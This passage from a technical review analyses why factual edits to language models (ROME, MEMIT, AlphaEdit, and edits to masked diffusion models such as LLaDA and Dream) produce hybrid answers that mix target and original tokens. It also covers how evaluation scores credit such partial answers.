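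Length should still matter somewhat, because a longer target has more positions at which the model can go wrong. Consistent with this, Sok and colleagues found that supplying the first token to unedited models helped less as answers got longer and more when the token covered more characters. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the improvement was among the smallest of the seven languages they tested, even though the models did comparatively well on Russian questions without the supplied token.

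Anyone planning an edit could estimate the risk of a hybrid answer by running the unedited model on the prompt followed by the target, with teacher forcing, and noting the probability of each target token after the first. If every later token is already the model's top prediction, the edit needs to change only the first token, provided that it doesn't damage the later predictions. If some later token ranks below a word from the original answer, the edit has to reverse that ranking too. To do so, it must shift the relative probability of the two by more than their current ratio, which was 15 for "November" and 12 for "Francisco" in the invented cases.

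This ranking of risks should matter mainly for edits that stop early, or whose effect weakens when the weights change or the question is worded differently. The editing loss is largest at the riskiest tokens, so the optimisation pushes hardest on them. For a token with probability p, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the token's own score rises, which is 0.96 for a token at 0.04 and 0.02 for one at 0.98. A search that reaches ROME's stopping point makes even a difficult target likely as a whole, at least on the prompts it used.

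The clearest hybrids in Tan and colleagues' list fit the prediction, because none of the openings "28", "Margery" and "Richard" determines the next word. But the list contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often the same model completed a date or a rare surname correctly.

Nobody appears to have tested the prediction on edited models. A proper test would sort edits by the lowest probability that the unedited model gives to any target token after the first, and compare targets of equal length. It would then give both the unedited and edited models the target's first token and let them finish the answer with greedy decoding. The unedited model's completions would show how much pretraining contributes, and the difference between the two models' completions would show what the edit adds after the first token.

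## Why an edit can fail after the first token

An edit from "FC Barcelona" to "Inter Miami CF" trains the model to predict "Miami" with "Inter" already supplied. When the edited model later generates "Inter" itself, the preceding text is the same as during the edit, so "Miami" should follow. If "Milan" or "Barcelona" follows instead, training on the editing loss has not produced the intended answer.

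Four explanations are plausible. The search for the target value may end while one token of the new answer still has a low probability. The new weights may reproduce only part of the value that the search found. A single vector may not be enough to produce a whole answer. Or parts of the network that the edit didn't change may still supply the original answer. Most of these explanations have some evidence, but nearly all of it comes from experiments that measured whether an edit succeeded and didn't record what the model wrote when the edit failed.

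### A low average loss with one weak token

The editing loss is an average over the target's tokens, so it can be low even when the model predicts one of them poorly. This table compares two invented edits, each with a four-token target. In the uneven edit, a wrong token has a probability of 0.55 at the fourth position.

| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Mean loss | Probability of the whole target | Greedy decoding |
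|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.39 | wrong at token 4 |
| Even | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.39 | whole target |

The two edits have the same mean loss and the same probability for the whole target. The even edit succeeds under greedy decoding because no rival token can have a probability above 0.21 at any position. The uneven edit produces a hybrid answer, with three correct tokens followed by a wrong one.

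Whether ROME would accept the uneven edit depends on its stopping rule. The loss formula given earlier adds up the tokens of the target, and on that formula a loss of 0.05 puts the whole target at 95% or more. The released code is more lenient, because it divides the sum by the number of target tokens. It then averages over the lead-in texts, adds the drift penalty and a small penalty on the size of the change, and stops when the total falls below 0.05. For a target of m tokens, the guarantee is therefore only

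$$P(\text{whole target}) \ge e^{-0.05m}$$

That is about 90% for two tokens and 78% for five, again as a geometric mean over the lead-in texts.

The uneven edit has a mean loss of 0.24, so the search would continue. On a single prompt, no short target could pass the rule if one of its tokens were less probable than a rival. Such a token has a probability below 0.5, which means a loss above 0.69. With a loss that large, the mean can be as low as 0.05 only if the target has at least 14 tokens.

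Averaging the loss over lead-in texts leaves more room for an unlikely second token. With ten texts and a two-token target, the mean covers 20 token losses, which may add up to 1.0 when the search stops. The second token could therefore have a probability of only 0.4 after one of the ten texts.

The search may also never reach the threshold, because it stops after a fixed number of steps and the code shrinks the change whenever it grows beyond a set multiple of the original vector's length. If the steps run out when the probabilities are those in the uneven row, the code keeps that vector. It doesn't check whether each target token is more probable than the alternatives, although the search has already computed the probabilities needed for that check. The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, with whatever threshold or step limit the user sets.

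This explanation rests on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have traced a real hybrid answer to it. For short answers, it also requires that the search ran out of steps or that the failure appears only after some lead-in texts.

### A target value that the weights only partly reproduce

An edit can fail even with a perfect target value if the edited weights don't produce that value. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, measured this gap in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, with 1,000 edits at a time. They computed the perplexity of the new answers first with the optimised vector placed directly in the network, and then with the updated weights. Perplexity here is the average of 1/p over all the edits, where p is the probability of the new answer, so a perfect edit scores 1. They then repeated the whole procedure,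 including the search for the vector, on the edited model.

The results for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, with facts from ZsRE, are the clearest:

| Round | Perplexity with the vector in place | Perplexity after the weight update | Accuracy | Success | Accuracy on rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 195,351 | 22.00% | 87.33% | 21.00% |
| 1 | 1.02 | 2,035 | 69.00% | 100% | 58.67% |
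| 2 | 1.02 | 40 | 98.33% | 100% | 87.00% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 100% | 100% | 88.00% |

The search found a nearly perfect vector in every round, so the failures after round 1 must come from the weight update. (The figure of 2,035 exaggerates the typical failure. In a batch of 1,000, a single answer with a probability of one in two million would be enough to produce it.)

"Accuracy" is the share of edits for which the new answer is the most likely next token. "Success" only requires the new answer to be more likely than the old answer recorded in the dataset. After round 1, the new answer was more likely than the recorded one in every case, but in 31% of cases a third token was more likely than either. Success is a very weak test, since the unedited GPT-2 XL already scored 87.33%. Even when an edit counts as a success, the most likely token may come from the model's own original answer, which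 may differ from the one in the dataset.

Baghel and colleagues consider only single-token answers, so a failed edit in their tables is wrong from the first token. Their results show that writing an edit incompletely lowers accuracy, but not whether it produces hybrids. It could produce them if some tokens of an answer need more of the change than others.

ROME's update formula makes this precise. Multiplying the new weights by a key k that differs from the averaged key k\* gives

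$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

α is the share of the intended change that the MLP produces. It equals 1 for the averaged key, but a real question has its own key, which depends on the text up to the end of the subject's name. In a left-to-right model, "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi's club is" have the same key if the tokenizer splits the name the same way, but "Which club does Lionel Messi play for?" has a different key because words come before the name. MEMIT's update doesn't follow this formula, but it can also produce less than the full change because it compromises between many facts.

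As an example with invented numbers, suppose the original answer is "3 September 1973" and the target is "28 November 1973". Before the edit, the model gives "3" 10 times the probability of "28" and, after "28", gives "September" 15 times the probability of "November". The complete edit multiplies the odds of "28" against "3" by 10,000 and the odds of "November" against "September" by 150. Suppose also that applying a fraction α of the edit raises these factors to the power α, so half of the edit multiplies the odds by the square roots of these factors.

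| Share of the change | Odds of "28" against "3" | Odds of "November" against "September" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 28 November 1973 |
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 28 September 1973 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | not reached | 3 September 1973 |

The model writes the hybrid when the share is between about 0.25 and 0.54. It gives the original answer below that range and the complete target above it. If the year is certain and the penalties are negligible, the complete edit has a mean loss of about 0.03, so it would pass ROME's stopping rule. The search can therefore succeed at every token and the edited model can still write a hybrid. A researcher could look for this range in a real model by multiplying the weight change by numbers between 0 and 1 and decoding an answer each time.

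How much of the change gets lost varies a lot between models. With the same method and dataset, GPT-J reached 98.67% accuracy in the first round, with a perplexity of 2.68 after the weight update. On Llama 2, a second round of MEMIT reduced accuracy on CounterFact from 91.67% to 14.33% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from about 42 to more than 9,000.

Comparing the two perplexities also shows when the search is at fault. PMET, a variant of MEMIT that optimises the attention and MLP outputs separately, left GPT-2 XL with an average perplexity of 12,599 on CounterFact even with the optimised vectors in place. No weight update can fix an edit whose target value doesn't produce the answer. For a target of several tokens, the same test would be to decode the answer once with the vector in place and once with the new weights. If only the second answer is a hybrid, the fault is in how the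 vector was written into the weights.

### One vector for a whole answer

ROME and MEMIT optimise one vector at the last token of the subject, and the whole answer has to rely on it. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, argue that this limits what such an edit can achieve. To succeed, the vector must make the target more likely than any other output. This is hard when the target is very unlikely to begin with, as with computer code or a mathematical derivation. It is also hard when the target is long, because the influence of one position tends to weaken with distance.

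They express the limit for N edits as

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}\Big(P_{h+\delta}(Y_i \mid X_i) - \max_{Y' \ne Y_i} P_{h+\delta}(Y' \mid X_i)\Big)$$

Here Xᵢ is a prompt, Yᵢ is its target, h is the hidden state at the edited position, and δ is the change to h that makes the target as likely as possible. An edit scores +1 if the target is more likely than every other output and −1 if it isn't, so 90 successes out of 100 give η = 0.8.

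The phrase "upper limit" overstates what the formula shows, since it contains no number and no term for the length of the target. It means only that an edit can't do better than its best possible vector, which assumes that the updated weights never outperform that vector. It also assumes that the model's answer is its most likely complete output, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and can miss that output.

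The evidence that long targets make edits less reliable comes from experiments. Jiang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B Instruct with MEMIT, using the same texts cut to different lengths as targets. As the target got longer, changing the prompt's hidden states shifted the target's probability less, and the edit worked less often. In another test with texts from several fields, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did much worse once the target exceeded about 30 tokens. On UnKEBench, a collection of long free-text answers, MEMIT reached a ROUGE-L score (a measure of overlap with the target text) of 30.49, not much better than the unedited model's 23.67. AnyEdit, which gives each chunk of the answer its own vector, reached 92.96.

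One of their printed failures looks like a hybrid answer. The question was about John Mayne's background in journalism, and the target answer began by calling him a journalist who had worked in the field for over a decade. The model edited with MEMIT wrote that Mayne "is a journalist and writer", then added that it couldn't find much on his personal background. The first words match the target, but they also follow naturally from the question, so the unedited model might have opened the same way.

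This evidence gives little reason to blame the single vector for a hybrid answer of two to five tokens. AnyEdit uses chunks of 40 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 for Qwen2.5, so it would also edit such an answer with one vector. A vector has enough room for the answer, since five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 amount to about 85 bits of information and the hidden state of Llama 3 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. The later layers could still fail to read the tokens of an unusual name out of that vector in the right order. But if short answers were a general problem, ROME and MEMIT would score poorly on datasets with many targets of several tokens, such as ZsRE, and they score well on it.

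### Training each token in its place

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* reports those scores for Llama 2 7B Chat, together with two versions of fine-tuning. The two versions, FT-L and FT-M, train the same MLP layer. They differ in where the model has to predict the target during training. FT-L uses the prediction at the last token of the prompt for all the target tokens at once, while FT-M trains each token after the ones before it:

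$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT-L}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT-M}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

| Method | What the edit changes | Where training predicts the target tokens | Edit success on ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | one MLP layer, by gradient training | all at the last prompt token | 53.93 |
| FT-M | one MLP layer, by gradient training | each after the tokens before it | 99.98 |
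| ROME | one MLP layer, to produce one vector | each after the tokens before it | 96.77 |
| MEMIT | several MLP layers, to produce one vector | each after the tokens before it | 95.37 |

FT-L can't reach a low loss on a target of several different tokens because it trains the model to predict them all at the same position. For "Inter Miami CF", the loss is lowest when each of the three tokens has a probability of one third. "Miami" is then as likely as "Inter" to start the answer. FT-L also never trains the model to write "Miami" after "Inter", so the puzzle at the start of this section doesn't arise for this method.

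With a target of one token, the two losses are identical, so the large gap on ZsRE must come from longer targets, apart from incidental differences in how the two training runs were set up. This gap is good evidence that, for a short answer, training each token at its own position matters far more than whether the edit works through one vector. But we can't tell from a low FT-L score alone how many of its failures began with the right token.

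The high scores of ROME and MEMIT also need some caution, because edit success combines the original question with rephrasings of it and may give credit for partly correct answers. The survey defines edit success as a match between the model's output and the target, yet FT-L scores 66.33 on WikiBio, where the targets are whole sentences from biographies. FT-L never trains the second word in its place, so it could hardly reproduce two thirds of those sentences exactly. If the score does count single tokens, MEMIT's 95.37 means that 4.63% of the tokens are wrong. With three-token targets and one error in each failed answer, about 14% of the answers would be wrong. Some of those could easily be hybrids, though the single vector would still work for most answers.

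### What the edit leaves in later layers

The three explanations so far concern an edit that is too weak at some token. The original answer could also return through parts of the network that the edit never changed. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem they call superficial editing, in which an edited model answers the plain question correctly but returns to the original answer when certain text precedes the question.

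Xie and colleagues used three kinds of added text: a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, and a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the Wikipedia summary brought back the original answer in 72.53% of AlphaEdit's test cases, 54.95% of ROME's and 52.75% of MEMIT's. They kept only cases where the added text had already worked against at least one of three editing methods, so these percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

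To find the cause, they ran each edited model with and without the added text. They then copied the hidden state at one position and one layer from the run with the text into the run without it, and looked at the probabilities of both answers. Two positions mattered:

- At the last token of the subject, copying had an effect in the earlier layers, where it mainly made the new answer less likely. The original answer still ranked behind the new one there, so the old fact had not simply been restored at the place where ROME and MEMIT make their change.
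- At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, copying a state from a later layer made the original answer more likely than the new one.

Xie and colleagues then looked for the component responsible for the reversal at the last position. They used the logit lens to translate the input and output of each layer's attention and MLP into probabilities over the vocabulary. The MLPs lowered the probability of the original answer, but certain attention modules in later layers raised it. When they switched off the most important of these modules and repeated the copying experiment, the original answer no longer overtook the new one.

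Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Xie and colleagues switched off only the heads whose own output, read through the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. The table shows the average probability of each answer, in percent, with the added text in place.

| Model | Method | Original answer, heads on | Original answer, heads off | New answer, heads on | New answer, heads off |
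|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

The heads clearly contribute to the return of the original answer, but they aren't the only cause. Even with them turned off, the original answer remained more likely than the new one on average in all six cases, and the new answer gained less than the original one lost.

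Xie and colleagues also decomposed each head's output matrix into separate directions (its singular vectors). In Llama 3 edited with ROME, removing the 10% of directions that mattered most for the original answer lowered that answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%. These directions also encoded the original answer far more often than the new one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected them for their contribution to the original answer.

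The same heads might produce hybrid answers. Once an edited model has written "28", that token occupies the last position, and the later attention layers attend from there to the question. If they still retrieve the original date, the model could write the original "September" instead of "November", even though the edit worked at the first token. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues did not test what happens after the model's own first token.

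A serious objection is that the heads may have copied the original answer from the added text instead of retrieving it from what the model learned in pretraining. The repetitions and the questions contained that answer, and a Wikipedia summary about it would normally name it too. When a user only asks for the launch date of Kosmos 611, the prompt doesn't include the original answer, so the heads can't copy it from there.

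A smaller experiment by the same researchers partly answers this. They made Llama 3.2 3B Instruct unlearn certain topics by training it to assign lower probability to the known text. They kept questions that the model then declined to answer, and used an optimised string of text to make it answer them again. An automatic search produced the string, which did not need to contain the answer. Removing the top tenth of the directions in the active heads lowered the probability of the original answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. This suggests that such heads can retrieve stored information, at least after unlearning, which is a different operation from replacing a fact. The experiment covered only 50 samples, and where the original answer had several tokens, the researchers measured only the first, although a hybrid answer depends on the later ones.

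The added text in the main experiments also favoured the original answer, but the first token of a hybrid comes from the new answer. The heads would therefore need far less influence to restore the original answer after a prefix such as "28", which leaves many continuations open, than after "Donald".

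## Hybrid answers in masked diffusion models

When someone edits a left-to-right model to write "Inter Miami", the editing loss scores "Miami" with "Inter" already in place, which is also the context the model has when it generates "Miami". Masked diffusion models fill in the positions of an answer in no fixed order, and the simplest way to edit one never scores "Miami" with "Inter" in place. In the clearest controlled demonstration of this failure so far, Park and Jo edited several masked diffusion models and found that many edits lost part of their target during generation.

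### How the model fills in an answer

A masked diffusion model learns by restoring hidden text. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper behind LLaDA, gives the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

Here x₀ is a text of L tokens, and xₜ is a copy in which a mask M replaces each token with probability t. The indicator limits the sum to the masked positions. The model can use the visible tokens on both sides of a masked position. Because t varies at random, the model learns to complete texts with few masked tokens as well as texts with many.

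To answer a question, the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, keeps the most probable predictions, and masks the others again. LLaDA's procedure treats each kept token as certain, so a wrong token stays in the answer and influences later predictions.

In this invented example, the edit target is "Inter Miami", each word is one token, and the model fills one position per step.

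| Step | Answer so far | Best candidates at position 1 | Best candidates at position 2 | Token kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both masked | Inter 0.80 | Miami 0.60 | Inter |
| 2 | Inter, then a mask | already filled | Milan 0.50, Miami 0.40 | Milan |

When both positions are masked, the model's top predictions are "Inter" and "Miami", which together form the target. Once the model fills in "Inter", "Milan" becomes more likely than "Miami", and the model produces the hybrid answer "Inter Milan". If the model had been more confident in "Miami" than in "Inter" at the first step, it would have filled the second position first, and any mistake would have come at the start of the answer.

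### Editing with every answer position masked

Park and Jo kept MEMIT's algorithm and changed only the input. For a target of m tokens, they place m masks after the prompt and search for a target value that makes each token likely at its own position. Without the penalty terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_v(y_i \mid x, \underbrace{\mathrm{M},\dots,\mathrm{M}}_{m})$$

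They chose the fully masked answer because generation starts from it. They also took the subject's key from this input, since the masks can affect the subject's hidden state in a model that attends in both directions. For a one-token target, this input covers the only prediction the model makes. For "Inter Miami", the model fills one position and must then predict the other from a partly filled answer, which the search never used.

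Park and Jo traced facts in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream to the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, the same site as in left-to-right models, and found that edits worked best there. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, dispute that the usual site applies to diffusion models. In their experiments, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit either destroyed knowledge that should have stayed or left the model unchanged. They traced eight facts from fictitious biographies to the hidden states of a broader band of layers early in generation, and adjusted a hidden state at every step instead of changing weights. However, they measured how strongly an edit suppressed old answers, not whether the model wrote a new one in full. Park and Jo's one-token edits succeeded more than 90% of the time at the usual site, so a wrong location is unlikely to explain why longer targets failed.

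### Success falls sharply with target length

The main comparison used the KAMEL edits, 200 at each target length. Park and Jo paired LLaDA with LLaMA 3 8B, a left-to-right model of the same size and depth. They paired Dream with Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights Dream's developers had started from. Both models in a pair received the same edits. An edit counted as a success if the generated text contained the entire target.

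| Target length | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 tokens | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 3 tokens | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 4 tokens | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Some decline is inevitable because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. But if each token failed independently at the one-token rate, LLaDA would write 72% of the four-token targets correctly (0.92⁴) and Dream 89%. The actual figures were 27% and 34%. The same calculation gives 92% for LLaMA and 100% for Qwen, and their actual results are fairly close to that.

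Three more pairs of models gave similar results. Between one token and four, the left-to-right models lost 9 to 18 percentage points, while the diffusion models lost 47 to 73.

The order in which LLaDA fills in tokens doesn't explain its hybrid answers. When Park and Jo made it fill its answers strictly from left to right, it succeeded on 54% of the two-token targets and 25% of the four-token ones, slightly worse than before. LLaDA was then generating in the same order as LLaMA, but during the edit, no later token had been scored with an earlier one already in place.

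Left-to-right models don't have this mismatch, but they can still fail on long targets for other reasons. Park and Jo also tried 100 edits from RippleEdits, a test of how an edit affects related facts. Most names in these edits have several tokens. With MEMIT, only 44% of the edits to LLaMA passed the initial check on the edited fact, compared with 99% for Qwen. The rates for the diffusion models were lower, at 18% for LLaDA and 20% for Dream.

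The diffusion models may also have been at a disadvantage in the main comparison. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit for each model individually, but for LLaDA and Dream they reused the other MEMIT settings from the models' left-to-right counterparts without retuning them.

### One correct token can spoil another

Park and Jo tested the mismatch directly on edits for which LLaDA's top prediction was correct at every position when the whole answer was masked. They filled in the first one or two target tokens and checked whether LLaDA still predicted the rest correctly. Because the supplied tokens were correct, a failure could not be due to an earlier mistake by the model.

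| Target length | A remaining token became wrong after one correct token | After two correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 33.1% | – |
| 3 tokens | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| 4 tokens | 53.4% | 19.0% |

In a left-to-right model, a correct first token usually makes the rest of the answer easier to predict, but in the masked diffusion models, one correct token made at least one remaining prediction wrong in a third to a half of cases.

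Such a failure can be temporary. With a four-token target, the first token may make the prediction for the fourth wrong, and the second could make it correct again. This may be one reason the failure rate is lower after two tokens. Another is that fewer positions remain to go wrong.

A correct token could plausibly do this damage in two ways. The search fitted the target value to a fully masked answer, so the later layers may process the same vector differently when the answer contains "Inter". The key may also change, because the subject's position in a diffusion model can attend to "Inter" as soon as the model fills it in. If the key then differs from the one used for the edit, the edited MLP may produce only part of the intended change. The key can't change this way in a left-to-right model, because the subject's position comes before the answer and can't attend to it. Park and Jo did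 not measure the two effects separately.

### What the failed answers contain

Park and Jo also examined the answers LLaDA generated without help. They call a failed answer a partial failure if at least one target token is in its correct position, and a complete miss otherwise. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Target length | Failed answers out of 200 | Partial failures | Complete misses |
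|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 81 | 60 (74.1%) | 21 (25.9%) |
| 3 tokens | 135 | 85 (63.0%) | 50 (37.0%) |
| 4 tokens | 147 | 88 (59.9%) | 59 (40.1%) |

At four tokens, 44% of all edits produced an answer with only part of the target in place, and 27% produced the complete target.

Only some of these partial failures are hybrid answers. Of Park and Jo's two printed examples, "trit", written for the target "trance", is a hybrid because it keeps the first token. The other, "dance", is not, because it keeps only the second token, "ance". A diffusion model can easily produce "dance" if it fills in "ance" first and then fills the position before it, although Park and Jo don't give the order in which the model filled the positions. They also don't report how many of the partial failures had a correct first token, so the number of hybrids can't be calculated from these figures.

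The examples also don't show that the original answer came back. Park and Jo let the models generate enough tokens to hold either the target or the original object, but they don't report how many failed answers contain pieces of the original. The "it" in "trit" could be left over from the original answer, or it could be a token the model tends to produce after "tr".

### Optimising over partly revealed answers

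Park and Jo's correction adds partly filled answers to the search for the target value. The first step masks the whole answer, as before. Each later step draws a number between 0 and m − 1, picks that many positions at random, fills them with the correct tokens and optimises the vector to predict the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\sum_{i\notin R}\log P_v\left(y_i \mid x,\; y_j \text{ for } j\in R,\; \text{masks elsewhere}\right)$$

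R is the set of revealed positions. For "Inter Miami", about half of the steps mask both words, a quarter reveal "Inter" and a quarter reveal "Miami". The search now covers the kinds of gaps that the model learned to fill in pretraining. The revealed tokens are still always correct, so the search doesn't teach the model to recover from a wrong one.

The correction improved success at every length on both main models, and also when Park and Jo reworded the prompt.

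| Model | Target length | Success before | Success after | Reworded prompt before | Reworded prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2 tokens | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaDA | 3 tokens | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| LLaDA | 4 tokens | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Dream | 2 tokens | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Dream | 3 tokens | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Dream | 4 tokens | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

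Part of the gain comes from a longer search. Park and Jo ran the corrected search on LLaDA for four times as many steps as the original, fully masked search, so they also ran the original for that long. This longer run reached 0.64, 0.44 and 0.39 for two, three and four tokens. At four tokens, the extra steps account for about 12 of the 46 percentage points, and the partly revealed answers account for the other 34.

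Revealing tokens at random positions also worked better than always revealing them from the left. On three-token targets, LLaDA's success was 0.76 with random positions and 0.585 with left-to-right order.

The correction also helps editing methods other than MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, LLaDA's success on four-token targets rose from 0.34 to 0.91. With PMET it rose less, from 0.57 to 0.67, perhaps because PMET writes only the MLP part of what it optimises into the weights. Some failures remained in every case, and Park and Jo accept that the mismatch is not the only reason edits with long targets fail.

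### How much the mismatch explains

The mismatch may not be the main reason that edits with longer targets fail. In one of Park and Jo's decoding tests, LLaDA filled all the positions of an answer in a single step, so it never worked from a partly filled answer. Without the correction, success rose only from 0.33 to 0.40 for three-token targets and from 0.27 to 0.31 for four-token targets. More than half of these edits therefore failed even in the state that the search had optimised.

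These net figures may understate the damage, because filling one position at a time can also rescue an answer, as when "Donald" makes "Trump" likely. They also mean that the test with supplied tokens covered only about 80 of the three-token edits and 60 of the four-token edits. The effect is real, but the test showed it only for the minority of long targets that LLaDA could predict in full to begin with.

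The fully masked state is probably difficult because the model can't use the answer's earlier tokens to predict the later ones. When both positions of "Donald Trump" are masked, the target value has to make "Trump" likely without "Donald" in front of it.

The correction also raised one-step success, to 0.78 for three tokens and 0.72 for four, although one-step decoding never involves a partly filled answer. A good part of its benefit must therefore come from something else. Searching under varied conditions may produce a target value that still works when the edited weights reproduce it imperfectly. Comparing the optimised vector with the edited weights, as Baghel and colleagues did in left-to-right models, could test this.

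### Combining the correction with another editor

Even after the correction, LLaDA wrote the full four-token target for only 36% of the reworded prompts. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) presented Multi-View Edit, an editor aimed at this weakness. They found that LLaDA's first attention layer carries the wording of the relation into the subject's position, so the subject's key depends on the phrasing of the question. Multi-View Edit fits a single target value to many versions of the same statement and averages the key over them. Some versions mask part of the relation, and others add text before or after the statement.

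Guo and colleagues then added Park and Jo's partly revealed answers as another kind of version and kept the other settings the same. They tested LLaDA on QAEdit, where the model answers natural questions in free text. They used 2,272 questions that LLaDA had got completely wrong before the edit. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct answer scored 0.5.

| Prompt | Partly revealed answers added? | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Mean score |
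|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | no | 17.6% | 14.9% | 67.5% | 0.250 |
| Edit prompt | yes | 35.0% | 16.1% | 48.9% | 0.430 |
| Rephrased question | no | 12.6% | 12.9% | 74.5% | 0.187 |
| Rephrased question | yes | 26.7% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 0.352 |

The share of correct answers roughly doubled, so the two methods seem to fix different problems. The share of partly correct answers rose slightly. Some hybrids may have become fully correct while other answers went from wrong to partly right, but the totals don't show whether this happened, and a partly correct answer isn't necessarily a hybrid.

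Guo and colleagues also conclude that adding the partly revealed answers removed most of the decline with answer length, but their breakdown by length supports this only weakly. They label the combined editor's scores as results on the edit prompts. Weighted by the number of questions of each length, though, those scores average 0.351, which matches the score for rephrased questions (0.352) and not the one for edit prompts (0.430). If the label is wrong, they compared edit prompts without the partly revealed answers to rephrased questions with them. The breakdown also measures length in words, and a one-word answer can still consist of several tokens.

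## How often hybrid answers are reported, and how scores treat them

Park and Jo counted partly correct answers in a diffusion model and found them after 44% of edits with four-token targets. Researchers who edit left-to-right models usually publish a success score instead of a count of errors, and the same hybrid answer can be a success under one score and a failure under another.

### One hybrid answer under five scores

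Suppose the original answer was "3 September 1973" (invented, as before), the edit target is "28 November 1973", and the edited model writes "28 September 1973". Each word is one token.

| Score | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-token check | whether the first token matches the target | pass |
| Token match ratio | the share of positions that match the target | 2/3 |
| Exact match | whether the answer equals the target | fail |
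| Containment | whether the target appears anywhere in the output | fail |
| CounterFact comparison | whether the target is more probable than the original answer | can pass |

These invented probabilities show how a hybrid can pass the CounterFact comparison:

| Answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 1973 (target) | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 3 September 1973 (original) | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
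| 28 September 1973 (hybrid) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The target is more than four times as probable as the original answer, so the edit counts as a success. Greedy decoding still produces the hybrid, which is more probable than either but isn't part of the comparison.

The hybrid gets partial credit under the token match ratio, and an edit that did nothing can get more. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a man whose employer changes from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and points out that a model may continue "Massachusetts" with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. If the edit has no effect, the model gets the first word wrong under teacher forcing and the next three right. Its ratio is then 3/4, higher than the hybrid date's 2/3,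 although the model would still give the complete original answer.

Unedited models therefore often score well above zero. Jeong and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct had a token match ratio of 26.00% on the ZsRE targets before any edit, compared with 0.87% on CounterFact, where nearly every target is a single token. The model may already have known some of the ZsRE answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports 33.1% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before editing, and prior knowledge can't explain much of that score because the ZsRE targets were deliberately false, such as "Java" as the language OpenCV was written in.

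Liu and colleagues separated what a model knew from what it could guess. They asked an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 ZsRE questions of the kind that test whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, and used GPT-5-nano to compare its answers with the dataset's. The answers disagreed for 67% of the questions. On these questions, the model still predicted 37.6% of the dataset's answer tokens under teacher forcing, only three percentage points less than the 40.6% it predicted on the questions where the answers agreed.

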